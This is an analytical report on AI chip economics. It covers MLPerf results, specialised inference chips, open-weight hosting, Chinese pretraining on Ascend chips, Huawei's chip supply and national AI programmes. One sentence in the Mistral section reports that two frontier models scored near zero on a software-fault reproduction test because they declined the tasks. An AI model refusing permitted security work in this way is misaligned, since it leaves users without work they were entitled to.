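There is less independent evidence about Google's chips because Google didn't enter its TPUs in the April MLPerf inference round, as taekim noted in *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*. *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026) timed prefill and decode separately on GPUs and newer accelerators, and found trade-offs that a single score hides. But the test used Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, and a chip that runs it well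 may struggle with a model a hundred times larger.

AMD is much further behind in large-scale training. Its largest entry in the November 2026 training round had 128 chips, compared with 8,192 for Google and 10,240 for Nvidia, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*. Companies don't have to enter their largest clusters, so these numbers aren't technical limits. But AMD entered neither the largest pretraining test nor the new reinforcement-learning test. Google did well in the pretraining test, taking 1.70 minutes on 8,192 chips, compared with 1.53 minutes for Nvidia on the same number.

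### Freeing general chips for research

Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing, all on general-purpose chips, and splits them evenly between research and serving customers. It then buys specialised chips to take over half of the serving. That frees 25 units for research, raising its research capacity from 50 to 75.

The developer still has to pay for the specialised chips. If these chips do the same work at half the cost, the developer gains 25 units of research capacity for the price of 12.5. The benefit may be greater in a shortage, when the developer might not be able to buy another 25 units of general chips at any price.

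A newcomer with 10 units and no customers already uses all 10 for research, so it has none to free up. The leader's advantage in research computing therefore grows from 5:1 to 7.5:1. A smaller company that also splits its computing evenly would get the same percentage gain as the leader, but only because it already has general chips and customers it can move off them.

OpenAI's split in 2025 was close to the one in the example. Anthropic has less to gain because, according to Downing, serving customers took at most 27% of its computing spending in the first half of 2026, down from 44% a year earlier. If it moved half of that work to specialised chips, its research capacity would rise by about a fifth.

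| Developer | Research before | Research after | Gain in months of frontier growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split, as at OpenAI | 50 | 75 | 3 |
| 27% serving, as at Anthropic | 73 | 86.5 | 1.3 |
| Newcomer without customers | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The last column again assumes that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year. The assumption that half of all serving moves is also optimistic. Jensen Huang said in March that Groq chips would take a quarter of the data-centre capacity for coding applications. If a developer that splits its capacity evenly between research and serving moved a quarter of its serving, its research capacity would rise from 50 to 62.5.

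The freed chips may be too scattered or too poorly connected for a pretraining run, but they would still be useful because much research consists of smaller jobs. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

### Reinforcement learning on inference chips

Developers can also use inference chips in training, to generate the model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning. If generating attempts accounts for 80% of the cost of a run and inference chips halve that expense, the run costs 40% less.

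Google tested this kind of training for the November MLPerf round. It used 640 TPUs to improve a model's coding, with some chips generating code while others updated the parameters. The updating chips spent less than 3% of their time waiting. Google used its older, general-purpose TPU v7, so the test doesn't show how much a specialised inference chip would save.

Very fast decode chips could shorten training runs in which each attempt is long. At 100 tokens a second, an attempt of 40,000 tokens takes almost seven minutes. At 1,500 tokens a second, Nvidia's target for AI agents that communicate with each other, it takes 27 seconds. But a developer usually cares more about the total number of attempts than the speed of each one. If it can generate thousands in parallel and keep the chips that update the model busy, cheaper and slower chips may be better value.

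A newcomer gains more from post-training on these chips than it does when a leader moves its customers to other chips. It can start from an open-weight model and pay only for post-training, which doesn't need thousands of chips working in sync. Companies with the most chips may also have less of an advantage in any single run, because Hardwareluxx found that adding chips sped up the reinforcement-learning test much less than the pretraining test. A leader can still use its extra chips to try many runs at once and keep the best result.

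### More revenue for training

Cheaper serving leaves a developer with more money for research, unless it keeps its general chips and uses them for that research, in which case its computing bill doesn't fall.

Anthropic's revenue was $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing* (2026). Based on Downing's percentages, computing to serve customers cost at most $2.4 billion, or 15% of revenue. The same calculation for a year earlier gives $1 billion, or 87%. Halving the 2026 cost would save at most $1.2 billion, which is useful but small compared with the $15 billion increase in revenue.

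Anthropic could gain far more from extra chips than from cheaper ones, because it has more demand than it can serve. It earned at least $6.70 for every dollar it spent on computing for customers. If new inference chips let it serve the people it now turns away, and prices stayed the same, it could put much of the extra revenue into training. A newcomer without a popular model doesn't have this unmet demand.

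Developers may also pass some of the savings on to their customers. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all get cheaper inference and compete on price, users pay less and the developers may have little more money to spend on training.

### Cheaper use of open-weight models

A developer that keeps its model's parameters private decides how much of any saving on chips to pass on to customers. But many companies can sell access to the same open-weight model, which makes it harder for any of them to keep prices high. Suppose a host charges $1 per million tokens and spends 60 cents on computing. A rival whose chips halve that cost can charge 70 cents and still earn the same 40 cents.

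Hosts of open-weight models can also switch chips fairly easily, since they can often use a version of the model that someone else has already adapted to the new chip. Daniel Svonava, chief executive of the inference company Superlinked, told The Information that his company was moving from experimenting with other chips to deploying them, according to Asianet Newsable. Chinese open-weight models account for a large share of the tokens people use, according to NDTV Profit's report on Michael Cembalest's paper.

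Chip competition therefore widens use most clearly in this part of the market. A hospital or a small software company could run a strong model on a few AMD GPUs or rented TPUs, and adapt it to its own work, without asking OpenAI or Anthropic for access. But somebody else would still have paid for the pretraining and decided what went into it.

Cheap inference may even discourage developers from releasing their models openly. A host that didn't pay for training can sell access for little more than the cost of computing, so the developer can't charge much more without losing customers. Developers with other reasons to give models away, such as building a reputation or winning business customers, may still do so.

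Chip sellers also have a reason to support open-weight models, because every company that runs one needs hardware. Nvidia promotes Vera Rubin with preliminary results on Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, according to ServerNews' *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1*. If AMD or Nvidia paid for training such models, competition between chip companies would help ensure that new ones continue to be released.

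If releases stopped, people could keep using the models they had already downloaded, and better chips would keep making those models cheaper to run. But the models would fall further behind the frontier each year. The supply of new models also depends on politics, since Chinese companies increasingly use American chips in overseas data centres, and the US House of Representatives has passed a bill to restrict that access.

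## How far can Chinese developers get on domestic chips?

Chinese developers have an unusually strong reason to use Nvidia's rivals, because American export controls restrict which Nvidia chips they can buy. In November 2026, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping its H200 GPU to China, according to VietTimes. Several Chinese developers now say they have pretrained large models on chips designed in China. These models were trained with far less computing power than American frontier models, and some of the chips contain Taiwanese and Korean parts.

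### What "trained on Chinese chips" can mean

Some headlines about Chinese chips are only about serving a finished model to users, which Chinese companies already do widely on domestic chips. One system used for this, Huawei's CloudMatrix384, links 384 of the company's Ascend 910 chips. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) explains that engineers store a model's parameters as 8-bit integers because the chips have no dedicated hardware for FP8, the 8-bit number format that recent Nvidia GPUs support.

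Other headlines are about post-training. In June 2026, a group that included Huawei and the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute said it had post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, updating all 1.6 trillion of the model's parameters (Feng, 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*).

The task was narrow, though, as the group taught the model to turn practical problems, such as scheduling and transport, into mathematics that other software can solve. The group's technical report, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), describes further training on specialist text and fine-tuning on about 10,000 worked examples. The model's average score on four tests of this skill rose from 70.2% to 77.3%. This shows that developers can update a very large model on Ascend chips, but DeepSeek had already pretrained this one.

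Saying that a model was pretrained on Chinese-designed chips is a much stronger claim. As recently as 17 June, Shen (2026) wrote in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* that none of China's top models were known to have been pretrained on them. Meituan announced LongCat-2.0 two weeks later, and Huawei and China Telecom have since published details of their own models.

The strongest claim a developer could make is that it pretrained a model on chips made wholly in China, not just designed there. In October 2025, Bloomberg reported that the research firm TechInsights had taken apart samples of Huawei's 910C and found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. A developer could therefore pretrain a model entirely on Huawei chips and still depend on factories in Taiwan and South Korea. No developer discussed here has shown that all its processors and memory came from Chinese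 factories.

### Who has pretrained on them

Pretraining on Ascend isn't new. *CodeGeeX* (2023) describes a programming model with 13 billion parameters that took two months to train on 1,536 Ascend 910 chips. Since then, developers have moved to much larger models and clusters:

| Model | Developer | Total / active parameters | Reported use of Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE | Huawei | 718bn / 39bn | All stages of training on about 6,000 Ascend chips |
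| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | 1.6tn / 48bn | Training and serving on over 50,000 unnamed chips |
| openPangu-2.0-Pro | Huawei | 505bn / 18bn | Pretraining on Ascend 910B chips |
| Spark-X2.6 | iFlytek | 293bn / 30bn | Training on unnamed chips and serving on a cluster of 10,000 |
| Xing4.1-Preview | China Telecom | 285bn / 17bn | Pretraining on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips |

All five use only some of their parameters for each token, like Zyphra's models.

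Huawei has an interest in showing that its chips can train good models. In Huawei's own tests, Pangu Ultra MoE scored about as well as DeepSeek-R1, released four months earlier. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports that the model solved 81.3% of the problems on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, against 79.8% for DeepSeek-R1, but did slightly worse on a coding test.

Huawei followed it in July 2026 with openPangu-2.0-Pro. Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026) treats the claim that Huawei pretrained it without Nvidia GPUs as still unverified. The released parameters can't confirm or refute the claim because they don't show which chips were used to train the model.

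LongCat-2.0 is the largest of the five. Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it trained and ran the model on a domestic cluster, but it didn't name the chipmaker, according to The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia*. The model is therefore evidence about Chinese-designed chips in general rather than Huawei's in particular.

China Telecom, a state-owned phone company, provides the most detail about its engineering. It trained an early model on 640 Nvidia A100s, then moved to a cluster of up to 8,000 Ascend chips, according to *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025). The company says it is now training models with a trillion or more parameters on Ascend.

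The evidence from iFlytek is thinner. The company says Spark-X2.6 gained its coding skills on "fully domestic computing infrastructure", according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026). Its chairman also said the company had overcome an efficiency problem in training models for long tasks on domestic chips. Neither statement identifies the chips used for pretraining.

Alibaba's plans may matter more, because its Qwen models are among the most widely used open-weight models. In November 2026, Alibaba said it was training its next models on chips from T-Head, its chip unit, and expected to pretrain and post-train most future models using only domestic chips. VietTimes reported this, citing the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. These are still plans, so nobody can test the models yet.

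### What happened at DeepSeek

DeepSeek tried to train on Ascend before most of these models appeared, and failed. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged the company to use Huawei's chips for the successor to DeepSeek-R1. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. People who knew about the attempt blamed unstable chips, slow links between them and weaker software. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia GPUs for training and kept Ascend for inference.

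DeepSeek probably pretrained V4 on Nvidia GPUs too. In February 2026, a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which it wasn't allowed to buy. The claim comes from one unnamed official, whose government has an interest in the matter, but it fits Shen's statement in June, two months after V4's release. TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6 trillion parameter LLM* also reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro made more limited use of Chinese chips than LongCat-2.0 did.

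V4's design may have been a poor fit for Ascend chips. When the Shenzhen group started post-training V4-Pro with publicly available software, it used only 11.7% of the chips' rated speed for the model's arithmetic. In one breakdown, communication between chips took 52% of the time. The group raised the 11.7% figure to 34.2% by dividing the model differently and rewriting the slowest kernels. Without those changes, it would have needed nearly three times as many chips to finish in the same time.

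Huawei and China Telecom avoided some of this trouble by designing their models for Ascend from the start. DeepSeek had years of code written for Nvidia chips and a schedule to keep, so its failure shows that even a very capable team may not be able to switch quickly, but not that nobody could pretrain on Ascend in 2025.

### How much computing the models used

openPangu-2.0-Pro has about 18 billion active parameters and learned from about 34 trillion tokens. The formula used for Zyphra's models gives:

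6 × (18 × 10⁹) × (34 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Training openPangu therefore took less than a fifth as many operations as GPT-4 and less than a hundredth as many as Grok 4. The comparison with Grok 4 is a little unfair because Grok 4's total includes a lot of reinforcement learning, while the openPangu estimate covers only pretraining.

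The same calculation works for other models with published token counts:

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Operations | Share of GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGeeX | 13bn | 0.85tn | 7 × 10²² | 0.3% |
| openPangu-R-72B-2512 | 15bn | 24tn | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 11% |
| openPangu-2.0-Pro | 18bn | 34tn | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 18% |
| LongCat-2.0 | 48bn | 35tn | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 50% |

The figures for the smaller openPangu model come from Huawei's *openPangu-R-72B-2512*. The LongCat estimate combines the active parameter count from Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* with a token count from ComfyUI Wiki's *Meituan Open Sources LongCat 2.0* (2026), a less reliable source.

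If the compute used for frontier training grows fivefold a year, the gap in training compute between openPangu-2.0-Pro and Grok 4 equals about three years of growth. openPangu also came out a year later, so Huawei was about four years behind in compute. It was probably less far behind in performance, because developers now get more from each operation than they did in 2022, and published methods and distillation help followers.

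Meituan says its LongCat-2.0 model performs about as well as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *China’s Meituan says its new AI model was trained on domestic chips*. But The Decoder reports that LongCat trailed Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on tests of following instructions, advanced mathematics and science, in some cases by a wide margin.

Pangu Ultra MoE's training speed suggests how long larger runs would take. Its roughly 6,000 chips processed 1.46 million tokens a second, or about 3.4 × 10¹⁷ useful operations a second by the formula above. At that speed, a run the size of openPangu-2.0-Pro's would take about four months, GPT-4's would take almost two years, and Grok 4's would take 46 years.

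Huawei would need around 820,000 of those chips to match Grok 4's computing in four months. The estimate assumes that a cluster that size would be as efficient as one of 6,000 chips, which it almost certainly wouldn't be.

### Fitting the model to the chip

The Ascend 910C has separate circuits for multiplying matrices and for simpler calculations. The matrix circuits are strong, but the other circuits and the connection to memory are comparatively weak. China Telecom's technical report, *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), explains that the company designed its 285-billion-parameter model around these strengths and weaknesses.

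A language model passes each token through a series of layers. Every layer adds some work for the weaker circuits, such as rescaling numbers and choosing which experts to use. China Telecom compared a 60-layer model with a 45-layer model of about the same total size. In the 45-layer version, each expert was a third larger and each token used eight experts instead of six. Large multiplications then made up more of the work, and the chips trained on about 10% more tokens a second.

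China Telecom also stopped using pipeline parallelism, a common way to fit a large model onto many chips. The method splits the model's layers among groups of chips and passes data from one group to the next. In training, corrections then pass back through the groups in reverse order, so the last group is idle at the start and end of each step. With four groups and eight small batches of data, the chips are idle about 27% of the time.

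Instead, China Telecom spread the parameters of every layer across many chips. Each chip collects the parameters it is missing just before it works on a layer. This takes a lot of communication, so China Telecom kept it within Huawei's SuperPoDs, blocks of chips joined by very fast links. Only the combined updates to the model travel between blocks.

The company tested the change on 1,024 chips:

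| Method | Time per training step |
|---|---|
| Simple pipeline | 36.4 seconds |
| Pipeline with a better schedule | 34.2 seconds |
| No pipeline | 31.8 seconds |

Removing the pipeline made training 14% faster than with the simple schedule, but only 7.5% faster than with the better one. The report's summary gives the gain as 16.1%, and VietTimes repeats that number. The 7.5% figure is more informative for a developer that already uses a good schedule.

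Some problems get worse as a cluster grows, so a developer that does well on a small Ascend cluster can still run into trouble on a large one. Ordinary processors hand out work to the AI chips, and if one is busy with another task, thousands of chips may have to wait. When China Telecom reserved processor cores for training and moved background tasks elsewhere, training speed rose by 1–2% on 512 chips and by 5–10% on 8,192.

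To avoid expensive trial runs, Huawei used simulations to compare about 10,000 possible designs for Pangu Ultra MoE. It chose one whose tables of numbers divide evenly into the 16-by-16 blocks that the chip multiplies. With this design and better software, the chips did useful arithmetic at 30% of their rated speed, up from 18.9% in an earlier setup. That isn't far below the 40% assumed for H100s in the earlier estimate.

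All these gains are self-reported, but the engineering details make it more believable that the training runs took place. A customer who switches to Ascend may also stay there, because a model with fewer, wider layers and software written for Huawei's fast blocks may need redesigning before it runs well on other chips.

### Can China make enough chips?

Each 910C contains two processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculations) and eight stacks of HBM. If Huawei has D working dies and M stacks of memory, the number of chips it can make is at most:

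the smaller of D ÷ 2 and M ÷ 8

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes chips for Huawei with a 7-nanometre process, which is less advanced than the processes TSMC uses for Nvidia's current chips. Export controls keep SMIC from buying the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, so SMIC prints them in several passes with older machines, which costs more and makes defects more likely.

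In February 2025, the Financial Times reported that close to 40% of Huawei's latest AI chips worked. At that rate, a wafer with room for 80 large dies would yield 32 working dies, enough for 16 chips at two per chip. Making a million 910Cs a year would take about 62,500 wafers, or 5,200 a month. SMIC, which makes these chips, also has to make processors for Huawei's phones.

Huawei also got dies from TSMC, which had made them for another customer before discovering in 2024 that they were ending up in Huawei's chips. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, put the number of dies at more than two million, and SemiAnalysis put it at 2.9 million. Those would be enough for 1 million to 1.45 million 910Cs if Huawei lost none during packaging. Once Huawei has used them, it depends on SMIC for dies.

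Memory could run short even sooner. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks, mostly from Samsung, before the United States banned such sales. That is enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's leading DRAM maker, was trying to produce its own HBM. SemiAnalysis expected it to make about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 910Cs.

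Huawei has also announced that its next generation of chips, the Ascend 950, will use HBM of its own design, but this will help only if a Chinese factory can make that memory in large numbers. Until then, SMIC could double its output of dies without increasing the number of finished chips.

### Why estimates of output disagree

Published estimates of Huawei's AI chip output in 2025 differ by a factor of about four. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. SemiAnalysis expected about 800,000. For 2026, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips and up to 1.6 million dies for all its Ascend chips.

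The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Each 910C uses two dies, so the 1.6 million dies would make 800,000 chips if all of them went into 910Cs. An estimate of what SMIC can produce will also be lower than an estimate of sales that includes TSMC's dies. Both sides of the debate about export controls use these numbers, and a low estimate helps those who say the controls work.

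Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 seems to lie in between. Huawei's share of the computing power that major vendors shipped was about 3% at the end of the year. If it had the same share of the more than 10 million H100-equivalents sold in 2025, it sold about 300,000. A 910C is worth roughly 0.8 of an H100 on Epoch's assumptions, so that is somewhat under 400,000 910C chips. From April to June 2026, Nvidia shipped almost 20 times as much computing power as Huawei.

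Other Chinese designers' chip counts overstate how much computing power they add. Alibaba's T-Head had delivered 560,000 of its Zhenwu chips by May 2026, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba releases new AI chip, stepping up hardware race* (2026). One of the newer models, the Zhenwu 810E, performs about as well as Nvidia's H20, according to TechNode's *Alibaba's T-Head unveils self-developed AI chip Zhenwu 810E* (2026). Nvidia designed the H20 to meet export limits, and its rated 8-bit speed is about 15% of an H100's. If all 560,000 chips matched the H20, they would equal about 84,000 H100s.

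### A separate supply or a costly substitute?

Chips made in China add to the world's computing power more clearly than chips from most of Nvidia's other rivals do. When AMD gets a packaging slot at TSMC, another designer may lose one. Nvidia wouldn't have used SMIC's wafers or CXMT's memory, so an Ascend chip made from them doesn't displace a GPU. But Ascend chips made with TSMC dies and Samsung memory drew on the same supply that everyone else uses.

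Domestic chips also let more organisations keep pretraining their own models. China Telecom's training cluster now has more than 12 times as many chips as the company had A100s. Meituan trained a model with half the compute used for GPT-4, a scale few companies anywhere have reached. Without domestic chips, export controls and shortages might have pushed either company into adapting other developers' models instead.

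But these developers are still small by American standards. At 0.8 of an H100 each, China Telecom's 8,192 chips equal about 1% of SpaceXAI's computing power at the end of 2025. Meituan's 50,000 chips would equal 6% or 7% if they were as fast as the 910C. Gary Ng, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Shen that Chinese laboratories relying on domestic suppliers "may not develop as quickly and efficiently as their US counterparts". He also thinks China is building a complete domestic supply chain, which few countries have.

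It is hard to say how many Chinese developers would choose domestic chips if they could buy Nvidia's freely. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia when Ascend failed, and other companies have rented American chips overseas, which suggests that many developers use domestic chips because their other options are poor. For now, domestic chips make up for some of the computing power that export controls take away. They have helped more developers pretrain large models but have not brought any of them close to the frontier in computing power.

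Alibaba could provide better evidence than any developer so far. It has money, experienced researchers and a leading family of models, so a weak result would probably be due to the chips. It also has fewer alternatives to domestic chips than it did a year ago, because in November 2026 the American government restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. If its next Qwen models keep pace with American models after pretraining on T-Head's chips, the main remaining obstacle for Chinese developers will be the number of chips SMIC and CXMT can help to make.

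## Would cheaper chips let more countries build frontier models?

Few countries can make their own accelerators, as China is trying to do, so most national AI programmes depend on foreign chips. Cheaper chips would help many of them train a competent model or offer one to the public. But to reach the frontier, a country also needs buildings, electricity, researchers, data and enough money to train one model and then the next.

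### Three national aims

Some governments want a domestic developer to train a frontier model. South Korea adopted this goal after Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in April 2026. In October, its science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told parliament that the country still had no access to Mythos and had to secure frontier AI as a strategic asset, according to Newspim's *종일 프런티어AI 공방* (2026).

A government may instead want a competent model under national control, even if foreign models are better. South Korea has run a contest for such models since 2025. The original goal was at least 95% of the performance of leading frontier models, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. But in August 2026 the government dropped the start-up Motif, whose model ranked tenth in the world and highest among the contestants on the Artificial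 Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from many tests. It kept teams led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage because Motif had done worse on usability, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026). The government therefore probably cared about more than reaching the frontier.

The easiest aim for a country to meet is control over where models run, which it can get by running a foreign open-weight model in a domestic data centre. Mistral, the French developer, sells this control to European customers but calls it "only one part of AI sovereignty". Mistral also sells models, so it benefits if customers want more than control over where models run.

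Chip prices matter most for running models and for training competent ones. South Korea has budgeted 250 billion won (about $185 million) for a public chatbot and AI agents in 2027 (서, 2026, *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*). Officials expect the money to cover renting about 2,000 Nvidia B200 GPUs, enough for 10 million users a day. In the model contest, the government values six months' use of 1,000 GPUs at about 40 billion won (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*). At that rate, the chatbot's GPUs would cost 160 billion won a year, or 64% of the budget, and halving the rent would free almost a third of the budget.

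Lower GPU rents could also have kept more teams in the contest. GPUs for the three remaining teams cost 120 billion won for half a year. At half the rent, all five original teams could have had 1,000 GPUs each for 100 billion. Nam (2026) reports in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* that Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said the eliminations were unavoidable because resources were limited. But rent also covers buildings and electricity, so halving the price of the chips alone would save less.

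These savings would last, because a chatbot for 10 million people doesn't need five times as much computing every year. A frontier project does, so its growing needs would cancel out a halving of chip prices in about five months.

The computing a national model needs also depends on how strictly the government defines "national". In January 2026 South Korea dropped Naver Cloud from its homegrown AI model race amid allegations that it had used foreign technology, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026). A government that requires training from scratch has to pay for pretraining, so chip prices matter more to it than to one that allows building on a foreign open-weight model.

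### Mistral and the frontier

Mistral has come closer to the frontier than any other developer outside the United States and China. In October 2026, it released a preview of Mistral Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters. The model scored 38 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. At least five Chinese open-weight models scored higher, with the best at 46. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the index in late September with 58, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* (2026).

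IO+'s *Mistral Large 4* (2026) calls Mistral's model of that name a frontier model and reports that it scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks. Artificial Analysis measured 27%, according to Tom's Hardware. The higher score may come from a different test setup, but Artificial Analysis's independent score is a better basis for comparing developers.

Large 4 does much better in cybersecurity. It scored about 82% on a test of reproducing and fixing real software faults, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored close to zero because they declined the tasks. A security agency might prefer Large 4 even though it is weaker overall.

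Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs in its own European data centres, according to Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami*. These GPUs have about as much computing power as 9,000 H100s. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier for H100s, they would perform about 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations in three months. That is a little more than OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023, and less than 2% of the computation projected for the largest training run in November 2026.

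Mistral trained its previous model, Large 3, on 3,000 H200 GPUs, according to NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so Mistral about tripled its training cluster between the two models, which came out ten months apart. At fivefold growth a year, the computing used at the frontier would have grown nearly fourfold in that time.

Buying 3,800 GPUs at $38,000 to $49,000 each would cost $144 million to $186 million, so halving the price would save Mistral less than $100 million on that cluster. Mistral had already planned a site near Paris with 18,000 Grace Blackwell chips in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Mistral AI launches Mistral Compute to deliver private AI infrastructure*. Many of those chips are for customers, so Mistral has to choose between renting them out now and using them to train a better model.

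### Other national programmes

Most of the figures for other countries are plans rather than working chips:

| Programme | Chips | Power or budget | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, France | 3,800 Nvidia GPUs for Large 4 | 1 GW planned by 2030 | Large 4 |
| EU gigafactories | About 100,000 per site, up to five sites | €20bn fund | None of their own |
| South Korea, contest | About 1,000 Nvidia GPUs per team | 40bn won per team for six months | K-EXAONE 2.0, A.X K2, Solar Open2 |
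| South Korea, frontier project | 10,000 Nvidia GPUs | 4.7tn won ($3.5bn) | Not yet started |
| United Arab Emirates | Nvidia, with some Cerebras | 1 GW planned at Stargate UAE | K2 Think, Falcon, Jais |
| Saudi Arabia | Nvidia and AMD | 500 MW planned with AMD alone | ALLaM |
| India | Over 38,000 shared accelerators | 104bn rupees ($1.25bn) over five years | Sarvam-105B |
| Japan | Mostly Nvidia | About ¥1tn ($6bn) over five years | PLaMo, Sarashina |

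The entries for the EU, the Gulf states, India and Japan come from announcements and press reports between 2024 and early 2026, so some plans may have changed. The budgets also cover different things. India's, for example, pays for training courses and start-ups as well as chips.

As of October 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Mistral's Large 4 as the best model from outside the United States and China, ahead of any from these countries. Motif's model scored 47 in August, but on an earlier version of the index, so that score doesn't mean it beats Large 4.

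Countries use chips from companies other than Nvidia for different reasons. The Emirati company G42 invested in Cerebras and became its largest customer, and it helped train Jais, an Arabic model, on Cerebras machines in 2023. Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, signed deals with both Nvidia and AMD in May 2025, so it has more than one supplier for a very large construction plan. India asks private cloud companies to offer whatever accelerators they have, so its pool includes chips from AMD and Intel. Japanese researchers trained a 13-billion-parameter model on Fugaku, a supercomputer the country already owned, which uses Fujitsu processors.

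South Korea has its own chip designers, including FuriosaAI, which works with Upstage, but the government is still buying Nvidia GPUs for training. In October an opposition politician asked Bae for a plan to bring Korean chips into the frontier project, according to Newspim. Korean companies also make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, so the country earns money from the shortage that makes the GPUs it buys expensive.

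### What a frontier programme needs besides chips

Building a data centre can take longer than the benefit of cheaper chips lasts. A planned site in the city of Pohang will supply 32 megawatts to computing equipment and cost 600 billion won (about $440 million), according to 김 in *포항 AI 데이터센터 6000억 '속도전'*. A state-backed fund selected the project in July 2026, and the site should open in January 2028. The compute used for frontier training would grow about elevenfold in those 18 months.

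Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a developer can buy up to $1 billion of GPUs in about six months, but that a $3 billion investment takes one to two years because it needs a new data centre. Each further tenfold increase adds about a year. xAI built its first Memphis cluster in 122 days, so a determined builder can be much faster. A public programme, however, also has to run tenders and get its budget through parliament.

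Electricity isn't a serious obstacle for a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. At 2,300 watts each, 10,000 Vera Rubin GPUs would draw 23 megawatts, so a site like Pohang's could probably power them along with their networking and other equipment. A gigawatt site needs about 30 times as much power. According to Newspim, Bae expects the country's AI data centres to need 8.4 gigawatts by 2029 and more than 15 by 2035, and wants more nuclear and renewable power to supply them. His ministry has proposed exempting data centres of up to 100 megawatts outside the Seoul region from an assessment of their effect on the grid, but companies want a higher limit.

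Rich countries have capital, but a frontier developer has to keep spending it. South Korea's 150-trillion-won National Growth Fund plans to put more than 10 trillion won ($7.5 billion) into AI-related industries in 2027, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Public Growth Fund to invest over 10 trillion won in AI-related sectors*. That is a little over twice the $3.5 billion the state plans to invest in the frontier project. But Anthropic spent $3.5 billion on computing about every ten weeks in the first half of 2026, which it could do because customers were paying it billions. A national laboratory without many customers would need another grant for each new model.

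The money for researchers looks small beside the money for chips. South Korea has set aside 25 billion won for a frontier talent programme, enough to pay about 37 engineers $500,000 each for one year. The companies will presumably pay most of their own staff, but they have to compete with American laboratories to hire them. Staff were among the largest costs of the frontier models that Cottier and colleagues studied. Bae told parliament that resources alone would not produce a model like Mythos.

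Data is a larger expense. The Korean budget includes 800 billion won for about a trillion tokens of high-quality data, or almost $0.60 per thousand tokens. Huawei trained openPangu-2.0-Pro on 34 trillion tokens, so a trillion would only supplement a much larger body of ordinary text. Cheaper chips wouldn't lower the price of the high-quality data.

Some countries also need permission to import chips. In November 2025 the United States allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s each, and without that approval their money would have been of little use for getting these chips.

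### South Korea's budget with cheaper chips

A lower chip price would reduce the largest expense in South Korea's frontier AI project. The government wants to choose a lead developer as early as February 2027 and start in March, according to The Standard's *South Korea plans to develop US$3.5 billion frontier AI model*. Of the planned 4.7 trillion won, 3.85 trillion is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs.

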